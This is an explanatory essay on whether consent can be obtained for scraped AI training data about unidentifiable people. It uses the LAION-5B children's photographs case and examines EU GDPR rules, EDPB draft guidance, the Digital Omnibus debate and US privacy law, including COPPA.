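# Consent for Scraped AI Training Data When the People in It Cannot Be Identified

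## Who is in a scraped training set, and in what sense can they not be identified?

Generative AI systems learn to produce text, images or sound from very large collections of examples. Developers get much of this material by web scraping, which means using software to copy the contents of public web pages. A good deal of it concerns particular people, including children, and comes from sources such as photographs, forum posts and family blogs. Under ordinary ethics, and in some circumstances under the law, people should get a person's consent before putting material about them to a new use. Yet a developer that scrapes the web has usually had no dealings with the people in its data and does not know who they are. This raises three separate questions: whether a consent requirement applies to such data, whether anyone could meet it, and whether an outsider could check that they had. The answers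 depend on who is in the data and on what people mean when they say that nobody can identify them.

A well-documented case is LAION-5B, a table of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with its accompanying short text, which the German nonprofit LAION published in 2022. The developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained on parts of it. In June 2024 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children from at least ten states. Human Rights Watch's *Australia*, released in early July, reported another 190 photographs, of children from across all of Australia's states and territories. Each time, its researchers had looked at less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries.

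Some of the captions and web addresses gave the children's names. One Brazilian picture shows a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister. Its caption and embedded data reveal both girls' names and the hospital in Santa Catarina where the baby was born nine years earlier. Another picture shows two boys aged three and four in front of a mural. The caption gives their full names, their ages and their preschool in Perth, and Human Rights Watch could not find this information anywhere else online. Families had posted some of the photographs, while schools and photographers hired by families had uploaded others. Some came from sources that had taken steps to protect privacy. For example, the dataset included a still of two boys from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams, although the video's maker had set it to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of the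 site's search results.

LAION confirmed on 1 June 2024 that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim, and it urged Human Rights Watch to encourage the children or their guardians to take the pictures off the public web. LAION was blunter with Information Age, an Australian technology publication, saying that everything Human Rights Watch had found was public and that the sample was tiny and "handpicked". It said that deleting a link leaves the original picture online for other collectors, most of whom keep their datasets closed, and that parents should not post sensitive material about their children in the first place.

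A single confirmed case is enough to show that the dataset includes identifiable children, and LAION confirmed more than one. LAION does have a point about the sample. Human Rights Watch did not explain in its releases how it chose the entries it examined, so nobody can extrapolate from the 360 photographs to the whole dataset. LAION's advice to parents is weaker, since it does not help a family whose school or photographer posted the photographs.

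LAION took three months to remove the photographs, releasing a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It had withdrawn the original the previous December after a Stanford researcher found links to images of child sexual abuse in it. LAION (2024) wrote that Human Rights Watch had sent it 399 links, that only some of them led to private information, and that it had removed every match regardless. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photographs were gone from the new release. By then it was counting children, 362 in Australia and 358 in Brazil, and these totals do not correspond neatly to LAION's links or to Human Rights Watch's earlier count of photographs (one class picture can show many children). The new version still holds over 5.5 billion image-text pairs, and Human Rights Watch thinks many more identifiable children are probably among them. It also pointed out that it could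 do this work only because LAION publishes its dataset, whereas outsiders cannot examine companies' private ones.

### From a family page to a model

Suppose a parent in Australia posts a photo of a birthday party on a family blog, with a caption that gives the child's name and age. The page's code includes the caption as alt-text, the description that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived large parts of the web since 2008, copies the page into one of its roughly monthly snapshots, which records the picture's address and the alt-text.

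*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION's software processed such snapshots. It found every image with alt-text, downloaded the picture, and discarded entries with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image. It then used CLIP, a model from OpenAI, to turn each picture and its text into two long lists of numbers, which can be thought of as arrows. If the text fits the picture, the arrows point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them is higher. The software kept English pairs with a cosine of at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages with at least 0.26. This cut some 50 billion candidates to just under six billion, without anyone at LAION looking at each picture.

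For each picture, LAION kept a row in a table with an identification number, the picture's address, the alt-text, the picture's dimensions, the cosine similarity, and automatic scores for pornographic content and watermarks. It did not keep the picture itself, and it relies on this in its legal disclaimer, which states that the datasets "only contain links and metadata". But the alt-text contains the child's name. LAION's documentation tells people that if they get a picture deleted from the website that hosts it, the picture drops out of LAION-5B automatically. This is true of the picture, at least for anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards, but the row, including the name, stays until LAION deletes it.

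A developer who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that visits each address and saves the picture. LAION supplies such a program, which can download the whole collection in a week on ten machines. The developer then has its own copy of the birthday party photo, and deleting the photo from the family blog does not remove that copy.

Stable Diffusion's developers then trained the model for 237,000 steps on the English-language part of LAION-5B at 256 by 256 pixels, and for several hundred thousand more on subsets with larger or better-looking pictures. At each step, the software adds random noise to a batch of pictures, has a neural network estimate the noise with the caption as a hint, and adjusts the network's weights to make its estimate slightly better. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output, and they make up the finished model.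 The model has no folder of photographs and no row for the birthday party. The picture remains only as a contribution to a very long series of small adjustments, and ordinarily nobody can identify that contribution.

Image models do not ordinarily reproduce their training pictures, but there are exceptions. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion captions from its training data and got back images almost identical to the training pictures. LAION's flat denial that models can do this is hard to reconcile with those results. Human Rights Watch did not report recovering any of the children's photographs from a model.

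### Whose permission?

Several people had some say over each of these pictures, and one person's permission is easy to mistake for another's. In a photograph of a girl at her school's swimming carnival, the girl is the data subject, the person the data is about. The school is the uploader. The copyright probably belongs to whoever took the photograph, perhaps a photographer the school hired, and that person can sell it. The site host runs the website and sets the terms on which software may copy from it. LAION, the dataset curator, chooses what to take from Common Crawl's archive, and a developer downloads the result and trains a model on it.

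Hong and colleagues, the source of most of these distinctions, note that the roles can overlap. A teenager who posts a selfie is subject, uploader and copyright holder at once, which may be why people so easily confuse the three. In the swimming photograph, the roles are split between different people. A licence from the photographer would clear the copyright but would not establish the consent of the girl, who may not know that the picture is online. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, now advises schools, as uploaders, to consider the interests of the people shown, including consent, audience and identifying details, before they publish such pictures.

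Schuhmann and colleagues treated a site host's permission as consent from users. They wrote in LAION-5B's documentation that Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site host tells crawlers which pages to stay out of, and "thus users consent to their sites being crawled". In the next sentence they conceded that the people in the photographs might not have consented even to the upload.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, does not accept the inference. Under its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), released for consultation in July, people who put data on an open web page have not thereby consented to having it scraped for a particular purpose, and the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent either. The draft also treats the scraper and a developer who reuses its dataset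 as each responsible, in principle, for their own processing. A developer therefore cannot rely on LAION's reasoning alone.

### What consent needs, and whether it needs a known person

Most accounts of consent, in ethics and law, have the same elements. The person must understand what she is agreeing to, the agreement must cover a definite use, and she must be free to refuse and to withdraw her agreement later. Whoever agrees must also have the right to do so, so a parent or guardian must agree for a young child. Not all of these elements depend on knowing who the person is.

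How specific a consent request can be hardly depends on whether the people in the data can be identified, because a curator can state exactly what it wants pictures for without knowing who is in them. LAION could not have told parents what they were agreeing to, even if it had known all their names, because it published its table for anyone to use. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended academic use only, but the table's licence allowed any use, and the data ended up training commercial image generators.

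A curator can partly inform people it cannot identify by publishing a notice, but it cannot tell whether the notice reached the parents at that birthday party. LAION notified nobody. Similarly, anyone can let strangers refuse without penalty, but whether a particular mother was free to refuse when she signed the school's photo form depends on what she thought would happen if she did not sign. In a submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that the way AI is developed and used does not let children or their guardians consent meaningfully at all. If that is correct, a curator could not get meaningful consent even by finding the parents.

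A curator cannot tell who is entitled to consent for a person in a photograph without knowing who that person is. Someone who writes in to approve the use of the Perth mural photograph might be the father of a boy in it or might be a stranger, and the curator has to establish which. The curator also has to know how old the child is now. Families and others uploaded some of these pictures a decade before LAION-5B existed, so a teenager in one of them is now an adult, and a parent can no longer consent for him.

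Revoking consent requires a way to match a person to a record, but not a name. LAION offered a tool that let people search for themselves by text or picture, and a form for requesting removal. But a person must first suspect that she is in the dataset, as Hong and colleagues object, and then do the searching herself, which a two-year-old cannot do. A successful request removes the record from LAION's table, but not from copies that developers have already downloaded, and it does not change models they have already trained.

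### Anonymous, unknown to the collector, or out of reach

According to the law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), people in scraped data are "rarely identifiable", so nobody can obtain their consent. This common explanation fairly describes the practical problem, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to data about identifiable people. If the people in LAION-5B were not identifiable, the GDPR would not require their consent or any other legal basis for using the data. "Identifiable" therefore has both a practical and a legal sense here, and "cannot be identified" covers at least three situations.

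In one of these senses, nothing in the data singles anyone out. A photograph of a beach may show swimmers only as a few dark specks, and nobody could tell who they are. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, a person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others, by means reasonably likely to be used, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. Data about people whom nobody can distinguish in this way is anonymous and falls outside the GDPR. A caption can make the swimmers identifiable if it names the school and the class that went swimming that day.

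A different case is the person whom the collector does not know but other people do. LAION does not know who the girl in the uncaptioned swimming carnival photo is, but everyone in her class would recognise her instantly. Her picture is still personal data. The EDPB counts means of identification available only through a third party, and it asks for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. It cites *OC v Commission*, in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a press release contained personal data. Because the release was meant for journalists, the court considered whether investigative reporters, who are better than most people at identifying someone, could do so. LAION published its table for anyone to use, so by the same reasoning the test should consider anyone likely to use it. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that institutions with large stores of face data might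 identify people in the dataset, and that the text might identify them too.

Many of the children Human Rights Watch found seem to appear without text that identifies them, since only some of the captions or URLs gave names. LAION said it could not confirm anything sensitive at many of the 399 links it received. If Human Rights Watch described its material correctly, a good part of those links lead to pictures of children with no identifying text. Such images also seem common beyond this group. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool, a dataset that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, contains at least 100 million images of real faces that its blurring tool missed.

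A developer that keeps such pictures on its own servers has a somewhat better argument than LAION. The EDPB accepts, following the Court of Justice in *EDPS v SRB*, that information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. The argument probably fails for photographs of faces, since the EDPB's scraping draft lists pictures among the data that identify people directly. A developer with the caption and the web address can also use those to identify the person. The rule may change. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, another law firm's note, reports that the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus package would write elements of *EDPS v SRB* into the definition of personal data, and that the EDPB opposed the change.

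These pictures should not be judged only by what the collector knows, because the people best placed to hurt a child with her picture often know her already. At least 85 Brazilian girls have reported harassment by classmates who used AI tools to turn photographs from the girls' social media profiles into sexually explicit fakes. Those classmates already knew who the girls were and did not need LAION-5B to find the pictures. In Australia, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), eSafety received over 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff with misused school images.

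The last group is people who are named in the data but whom the collector cannot reach. For example, LAION's table led to the names of the sisters in Santa Catarina and to a hospital, but not to an address, and the family may have moved several times in nine years. Whether reaching someone is too difficult is a matter of degree. The EDPB's scraping draft gives two contrasting examples of the duty to inform people. In the first, a developer collects forum and social media posts going back twenty years, without direct identifiers, from thousands or millions of people, and writing to each of them would take disproportionate effort. In the second, a developer scrapes a closed group of 5,000 people, including their full names and email addresses, and should write to them all.

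LAION-5B as a whole is closer to the first case, but some of its rows are closer to the second. Reading the table without a break, at one minute per entry, would take a person about 11,000 years, so LAION could not have traced everyone in it. But a call to the preschool might have been enough to trace the two boys in Perth. Article 11 of the GDPR excuses a controller from gathering extra information merely to identify people, but identifying these two took none, because their names were already in the table.

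## When does the law require consent for scraped data, and what does it ask when nobody can be reached?

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, and consent is only one of them. An organisation may also use data that it needs to perform a contract with the person, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel, or to obey a law, as an employer does when it reports wages to the tax office. It may use data to save someone's life or to carry out a public task. The last basis, legitimate interest, covers uses that serve a lawful aim of the organisation or of someone else, provided that the person's own interests do not outweigh it. So a developer that could never have asked the girl at the swimming carnival for consent has not broken the law for that reason alone, but it must find another basis or leave her picture out.

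Most of the listed legal bases do not fit scraping. The developer of an image generator has no contract with the people in its pictures, no statute requires it to train a model, and public tasks belong mainly to public bodies. The EDPB takes a similar view in its draft scraping guidelines, writing that consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis" because a scraper probably cannot identify and ask everyone beforehand. It adds that some people do not even know that data about them is online. A developer also cannot treat an open web page or a missing robots.txt file as consent.

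The draft covers only private organisations that scrape data to train generative AI, or that train it on a dataset someone else has scraped. It leaves out data brokers that only hold datasets for others and do not intend to train anything themselves. The GDPR still applies to them, but a curator in that position will get little help from the draft in working out its duties.

### Legitimate interest, step by step

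That leaves legitimate interest, which private developers already often rely on. The developer must have a legitimate aim and need the personal data to achieve it, and the interests of the people in the data must not take precedence.

The aim must be lawful, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Few developers should have trouble with this. The EDPB has accepted building a chatbot to assist users or a system to detect fraud as possible examples. If a company training a general-purpose model does not yet know how people will use it, the EDPB recommends that the company state whether its objective is commercial, scientific or public, and whether the model is for internal or external use.

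Necessity is harder to show, because the developer has to consider whether an equally effective method would intrude less. The EDPB does not object to very large training sets as such, but it does object to personal data that the model could do without. It suggests narrower collection, synthetic data, or pseudonymised data, in which a code or placeholder replaces the name. Hong and colleagues report that when the curators of CommonPool trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on their data with and without blurred faces, the two performed similarly on the curators' benchmarks. A developer of that kind of model would struggle to argue that it needed the girl's face. The developer of an image generator has a better argument, since the model has to learn to draw faces from some faces, even if it needs no particular child's.

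In the balancing test, the developer weighs its aim against the interests of the people in the data. It has to consider how private the data are, how much it is collecting and how indiscriminately, and what could happen to people as a result. The EDPB mentions deepfakes and a "chilling effect", in which people who write anonymously censor themselves for fear that a model could reveal who they are. The law gives particular weight to the interests of children.

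Much then depends on what people could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, someone who posts on an open platform can reasonably expect developers to train on her posts if the platform does not ban scraping and tells users that others may scrape what they post. She cannot reasonably expect this if the platform blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep software out) and states that it does not allow AI training on its users' data. A developer cannot create the expectation simply by publishing the notices that the law requires. Both examples concern people who upload data about themselves, so they are little help when a preschool uploads data about a four-year-old.

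If the balancing test goes against a developer, the developer may add safeguards and repeat the test. These safeguards must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's suggestions include excluding pages that only logged-in users can see, letting people join an opt-out list before collection begins, and removing duplicate records from the training set to limit memorization.

In one EDPB example, a developer could generally rely on legitimate interest. It builds a text generator using only freely accessible sources, where the data subjects manifestly made the content public themselves. It uses copyrighted work only where the owner has not objected to text and data mining. It takes steps to keep the model from memorizing and repeating its training data, restricts harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights where it can re-identify them, and names its sources in a public privacy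 policy. In a second example, an organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest. It collects publicly available voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator, and does nothing extra to protect the recordings or limit malicious reuse.

In these two examples, one developer adopts nearly every safeguard and the other adopts none, and they also use different kinds of data and sell different products. Most real developers are somewhere in between, and the examples do not show them how much is enough. Developers who train on photographs face a further difficulty. The developer that passes uses only material that the data subjects made public themselves, but a table like LAION's gives a picture's address and caption without recording who posted it or whether the people in it knew. The swimming photograph, for instance, was posted by the school. However many safeguards the developer of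 an image model adopts, it therefore cannot show that it fits squarely within the approved example.

Developers do this weighing themselves, and normally don't need anyone to approve the result before they start scraping. A regulator can demand to see the assessment afterwards. Everyone else usually sees only the privacy policy.

### Telling people whom nobody can write to

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a developer that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person its identity, why it is using the data and on what legal basis, where the data came from, and what rights the person has. This duty applies whatever the legal basis, and the developer must normally meet it within a month. Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty to inform people individually where doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

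The exception is meant especially for archives, research and statistics, and the EDPB warns other organisations against relying on it routinely. A developer that wants to use it must weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not being told, considering the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards it has adopted. It makes this assessment for the dataset as a whole, not record by record. A curator might have traced the two boys in front of the mural in Perth with one call to their preschool, but it need not make the call if informing everyone in the dataset would be disproportionate.

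A developer that does not notify people individually must always publish the information instead. The EDPB expects a plain-language notice on the developer's website that covers the categories of data, the purposes, the legal basis, people's rights, and the sources. A developer that cannot list every source should list as many as it can, describe the types it has left out, and explain why. The EDPB also recommends, but does not require, a searchable list of the domain names and addresses of the scraped pages, with the date or period of collection. This list would help parents most. They are unlikely to read the privacy policies of AI companies they have never dealt with, but someone worried about a preschool's photographs could look up the preschool's website.

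The EDPB applies the exception to two examples, twenty years of forum posts and a closed group of 5,000 named people, and only the developer that scraped the group has to write to everyone. The cases differ in the number of people, the age of the data (the group's discussions are from the last two years) and whether the developer has contact details. Because all three change together, the examples leave unclear what a developer should do about 5,000 recent members who left no address, or about two million people whose addresses it holds. Sending two million emails costs a company very little, so it would have trouble calling that effort disproportionate. Having a way to reach people therefore seems like it should count for more than how many there are.

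In the EDPB's forum example, the developer publishes a notice and also takes protective measures, such as leaving out pages on which people are directly identifiable. A developer that followed the example closely would therefore have left out the page with the Perth boys' full names, and would have had no one to contact.

The closed group is also the only case here where consent looks feasible, because a developer that emails 5,000 people to inform them could ask their permission in the same message. The GDPR does not require it to ask. Members are entitled to be informed and may object, but the developer can still try to rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. That might fail, because the discussions took place in a closed group and the EDPB treats material behind a login as something a careful scraper leaves alone.

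Article 11 excuses a developer from gathering extra information just to identify people. If the developer can show that it cannot identify a person who makes a request, Articles 15 to 20 do not apply. Those articles give people the rights to see their data, correct it, have it erased, restrict its use, and receive it in a portable form. The rights apply again once the person supplies information that lets the developer identify her. Article 11 does not suspend the right to object in Article 21, but in practice an objector will usually also have to help the developer find the record.

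Hong and colleagues describe a case in which someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A member of LAION's team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION hosted none of them. By pointing to the records, this person had done what Article 11 asks for. The reply covered the images but not the row about this person in LAION's own table. Since the person had come forward, Article 11 seems unlikely to excuse a curator from dealing with that row.

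This would be harder for other people, such as the family of the girl in the uncaptioned swimming photograph, who may not know the address of the page it came from. They might then have to send the curator another photograph of her so that it can search for a match, which means giving more data about her to an organisation they want to have less.

### Is it better not to know?

An obvious complaint about Articles 11 and 14(5)(b) is that, together, they let a developer owe people less the less it knows about them. A developer that holds 5,000 email addresses must send 5,000 messages and answer every request that comes back, while one that takes a thousand times as much data from people it cannot identify can publish a web page instead. Having more people in the data also helps the developer, because their number counts towards showing that contacting them would take disproportionate effort.

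Some of this is sensible. If the law required developers to be able to identify everyone in their data, they would have to build a register of names and faces to honour those people's rights, which would be worse for them than the problem it was meant to solve. Stripping the names from forum posts also makes the posts less dangerous, so it is reasonable for a company that does this to have lighter duties.

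However, leaving names unread does not remove them. Article 11 does not cover names already in the table, such as those of the boys in Perth, and a developer in LAION's position would be unaware of them only because it had not looked.

The main reply to the complaint is that other duties apply to developers whether or not they know whose data they hold. Under the principle of data minimisation, a developer may process only the personal data it needs, and the EDPB expects it to decide what that is before scraping begins. It should set precise criteria for collection, make an inventory of what it will hold, and exclude kinds of websites that predictably contain data about vulnerable people. Filters should then catch items with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers. A developer that lets a crawler follow every link has skipped these steps, so it has little excuse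 for not knowing what it collected. Large, indiscriminate collection makes individual notice less likely to be required, but it also makes the balancing test harder to pass. The principle of accountability requires the developer to be able to demonstrate that it complied with these duties.

That answer is good as far as the text of the law goes, but less convincing as a description of what will happen. The EDPB concedes that it is "not obvious" how a developer can be accountable for a dataset whose contents it cannot determine, and then says that it must be. Someone who gets an email from a developer can object, complain to a regulator, or tell a journalist. If a developer fails to minimise its data, only a regulator that looks inside the dataset is likely to notice, and companies often do not disclose what they trained on, as Hong and colleagues point out. Unless regulators do look, a developer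 is probably better off not knowing who is in its dataset, even though the GDPR does not intend this.

### The Council's position on Article 88bis

The EU may soon change these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several of the EU's digital laws and write into the GDPR that legitimate interest can be a basis for using personal data in AI. In April 2026, a draft in the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, rejected the new article, then numbered 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the matter as closed. By September, a leaked draft from Ireland, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, had brought the article back as Article 88bis. The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 21 October and announced the same day in Council of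 the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), includes Article 88bis.

Accounts differ on how the regulators received the original idea. Agence Europe wrote that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported it, provided it came with safeguards. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of presentation slides, reports that in their joint opinion of February 2026 they saw no need to add the legal basis. Both may be fair summaries, because someone who thinks developers can already use legitimate interest might consider a new article unnecessary but still accept it if it comes with protections.

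KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, paraphrases the agreed text in some detail. Under Article 88bis, organisations may process personal data without consent when developing and operating an AI system or model, on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The balancing test in Article 6(1)(f) still applies. Safeguards and the right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever the legal basis. A separate, narrower exception covers special categories of data.

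The Council kept the wording of the GDPR's definition of personal data but proposes a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. If one organisation replaces the names in a dataset with codes and passes it to another that cannot identify anyone, the data would not count as personal for the recipient. They would become personal again if the recipient passed them to somebody who could identify the people. A developer that bought suitably coded data would therefore have no GDPR duties for them, whereas Article 11 lifts only some duties from a developer that cannot tell whose data it holds. Scraped photographs should rarely qualify, since a face identifies a person without a name. Scraped text may not qualify either, since a developer can often find its source by searching for a sentence from it.

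The sharpest criticism has come from the privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. Its *AI* (2026) calls the Council's decision a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argues that processing in the context of AI would automatically become lawful, because the law would presume that a company's interest overrides everyone else's, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company and for things they typed into chats or social media decades ago. It objects that the Council's safeguards merely refer to Article 21, on the right to object, and Article 24, on organisational measures, which would apply anyway. Schrems expects the largest American companies to gain most because they have collected the most data. noyb also complains that the Commission used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

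*Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE), raises a related concern about the leaked September draft. It protests that the draft dropped the Commission's protections on data minimisation, transparency, children and the right to object. The October text restores the right to object. ETUCE also argues that a general recognition of AI as a legitimate interest may work as a presumption, and so tilt the balancing test towards companies even though the test formally remains.

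The Council argues mainly that the changes would cut costs and make the law clearer. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects them to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while keeping established policy goals. An earlier note from the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the same two aims to the Commission's proposal. KIberblick makes the most practical argument, that AI companies already rely on legitimate interest to train their models but lawyers dispute whether they may. The new article would settle the dispute.

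noyb seems right about the references to Articles 21 and 24, which add little if those articles apply regardless. But the same reasoning counts against its claim that AI processing would be lawful automatically. If existing rules go on applying when nobody repeats them, so does the balancing test in Article 6(1)(f), which Article 88bis expressly refers to. On a narrow reading, the new article settles only that developing AI can be a legitimate aim, which the EDPB already accepts, and developers would still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test. ETUCE's version of the worry is harder to dismiss. Courts tend to assume that legislators meant to change something, and a judge who asks what Article 88bis is for might conclude that it gives AI developers a head start. How much it would change depends on which of these readings prevails, and a sentence in the final text could decide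 it.

The proposal is not law yet. Parliament must still adopt its own position and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Members have tabled more than a thousand amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them by their effect on privacy. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both could be true, since the objections Rudl attributes to Germany concern the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

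*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64 percent of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The survey is small and covers one industry in one country. If the question was worded this way, it also implied that organisations need consent now, which they generally do not.

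### "Publicly available" information in the United States

Several comprehensive state privacy laws in the United States exempt "publicly available" information. Where the exemption applies, those laws do not require consent, balancing or notice.

California's Consumer Privacy Act excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. This includes information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made available to the general public, and information lawfully available from widely distributed media. It also includes information that the person disclosed to others who then made it available, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. Biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge does not count as publicly available.

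If a company in California trains on a school's swimming photograph of a girl, it could argue that her parents let the school have pictures of her and put no limit on who could see them. The company does not know what the parents agreed with the school, but it needs only a reasonable basis for its belief. A still from an unlisted video is harder to defend, because the maker tried to limit who would find it. In the EU, a developer would weigh the same facts in a balancing test. The EDPB's rule of thumb is that people who make their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it, but the developer must still weigh the other facts.

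The exemption makes some sense, because anyone may read an open web page, and restricting the use of every name on one would make trouble for search engines, archives and reporters as well as AI companies. The exemption also spares businesses from having to reach people who cannot be reached. Hong and colleagues think it does too much harm. In CommonPool, which consists entirely of links and text from public pages, they found passport numbers, credit card numbers and many résumés. A person who puts a résumé online wants an employer to read it, and probably nobody meant to publish a passport number. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink what "publicly available" means, so that privacy law can put real limits on AI built from indiscriminate scraping.

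This criticism is persuasive about material that somebody else posted, or that the person posted by mistake, because the person did not choose to make it public. It is less decisive where people knowingly published something for everyone. In that case, the two sides disagree about whether agreeing to have readers amounts to agreeing to have one's writing used for training.

Where the law does not protect people in public data, they depend more on the websites that host it, but Hong and colleagues show that these websites can do little. They note that robots.txt is not legally enforceable and that critics have accused AI crawlers of ignoring it. Many sites have used it since 2023 to turn AI scrapers away. Common Crawl obeys it, but CommonPool draws on Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many of these sites had objected. The program that downloads CommonPool's pictures obeys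 tags on individual images but does not check a site's current robots.txt, which one of its developers said was for practical reasons. Companies could therefore still download old photographs from the website of a preschool that shut out AI scrapers in 2024. In the EU, a developer that runs the program is collecting data itself, and the EDPB says that it should leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, so it would have to check robots.txt separately.

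## What stricter rules protect children and other groups?

In addition to the general rules that cover everyone's data, lawmakers have set stricter ones for children and for information that can do unusual damage, such as health records and face scans. Several of these stricter rules normally require consent from the person or a parent, which the general rules rarely do. However, lawmakers wrote most of them for companies that deal with the person directly, so some hardly affect a developer that copied a photograph from a school's website.

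| Rule | Who consents | Whom it binds | Does it reach a scraper with no relationship to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA Rule (United States) | A parent, for a child under 13 | Commercial websites and online services that gather information from children | Almost never |
| GDPR, Article 8 (EU) | A parent, for a child under 16, or under a lower national limit of at least 13 | Online services offered directly to children that rely on consent | No |
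| General Data Protection Law, Article 14 (Brazil) | A parent, for a child under 12, unless another legal basis applies | Organisations that process children's data | Yes, in principle |
| GDPR, Article 9 (EU) | The person, explicitly, unless another exception applies | Organisations that process special categories of data | Yes, but courts and regulators differ on how far |
| Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois) | The person or a legal representative, in writing | Private organisations that obtain face scans and similar data | Yes, if it scans faces and does so in Illinois |

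None of these rules provides for consent by a group as a whole, such as an Indigenous people.

### Asking a parent in the United States

The main federal privacy law for children in the United States is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a regulation called the COPPA Rule. A commercial website or online service directed at children under 13 must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child. A general website has this duty only if it actually knows that a child under 13 is giving it information. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to FTC staff guidance.

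"Verifiable" means that the company must make a reasonable effort to check that the person agreeing is the child's parent. The current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists acceptable methods, including a signed form, a card payment system that notifies the account holder, a call with trained staff, and a face match against the parent's photo identification. Each method works only if the company can reach the parent. The child usually supplies the parent's contact details, which the company may collect for this purpose.

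The Federal Trade Commission tightened the Rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies may no longer keep a child's information indefinitely, and biometric identifiers such as faceprints now count as personal information. Companies must also get separate consent before disclosing a child's information to others, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In the explanation published with the amendments, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the agency wrote that disclosure for training or developing AI is never integral.

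If the maker of a drawing app wants to sell its recordings of children's voices to an AI company, it must now ask parents specifically about the sale, tell them who the buyer is or what kind of company it is, and let the child keep using the app if the parents refuse. If the maker trains its own model instead, it must still describe that use and get consent, but it may put everything into one request. A parent who objects only to the training may then have to refuse the whole app.

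None of this protects the girl at the swimming carnival. The Rule counts a photograph that shows a child as personal information, but a company needs consent only for what it collects, and the Rule defines collecting as gathering personal information "from a child". Her picture was posted by the school, and FTC staff say in their guidance that COPPA does not apply to information about children that a company collects from parents or other adults. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the staff have applied this even to photographs that adults upload to a children's site, as long as the adults use a part of it that is not meant for children. The Rule therefore did not cover the picture when the school published it, and copying it afterwards does not change that.

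A picture that a child posted herself is a harder case. If an eleven-year-old puts a selfie on a game's public message board, the game company has collected it, because the definition of collecting includes enabling a child to make her information public. The company should have got a parent's consent first. The Rule probably doesn't bind a scraper who copies the selfie, even if, as a parent might argue, the scraper has also collected it from her because the definition covers gathering "by any means". The Rule binds operators, who gather information from or about the users of their own service, and the girl never used the scraper's service. It does extend to some third parties, such as an advertising network with code on a children's site, but only when they know that they are collecting directly from that site's users.

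The scraper's argument seems stronger, and a 2025 FTC statement about a different problem also supports it. The agency wrote that a company that learns a visitor's age from a source other than the child, such as a third-party platform, has not collected personal information under the Rule. LAION would have a further defence, because the Rule exempts most nonprofits. Its location in Germany would not exempt it, since foreign services that knowingly collect information from children in the United States must comply.

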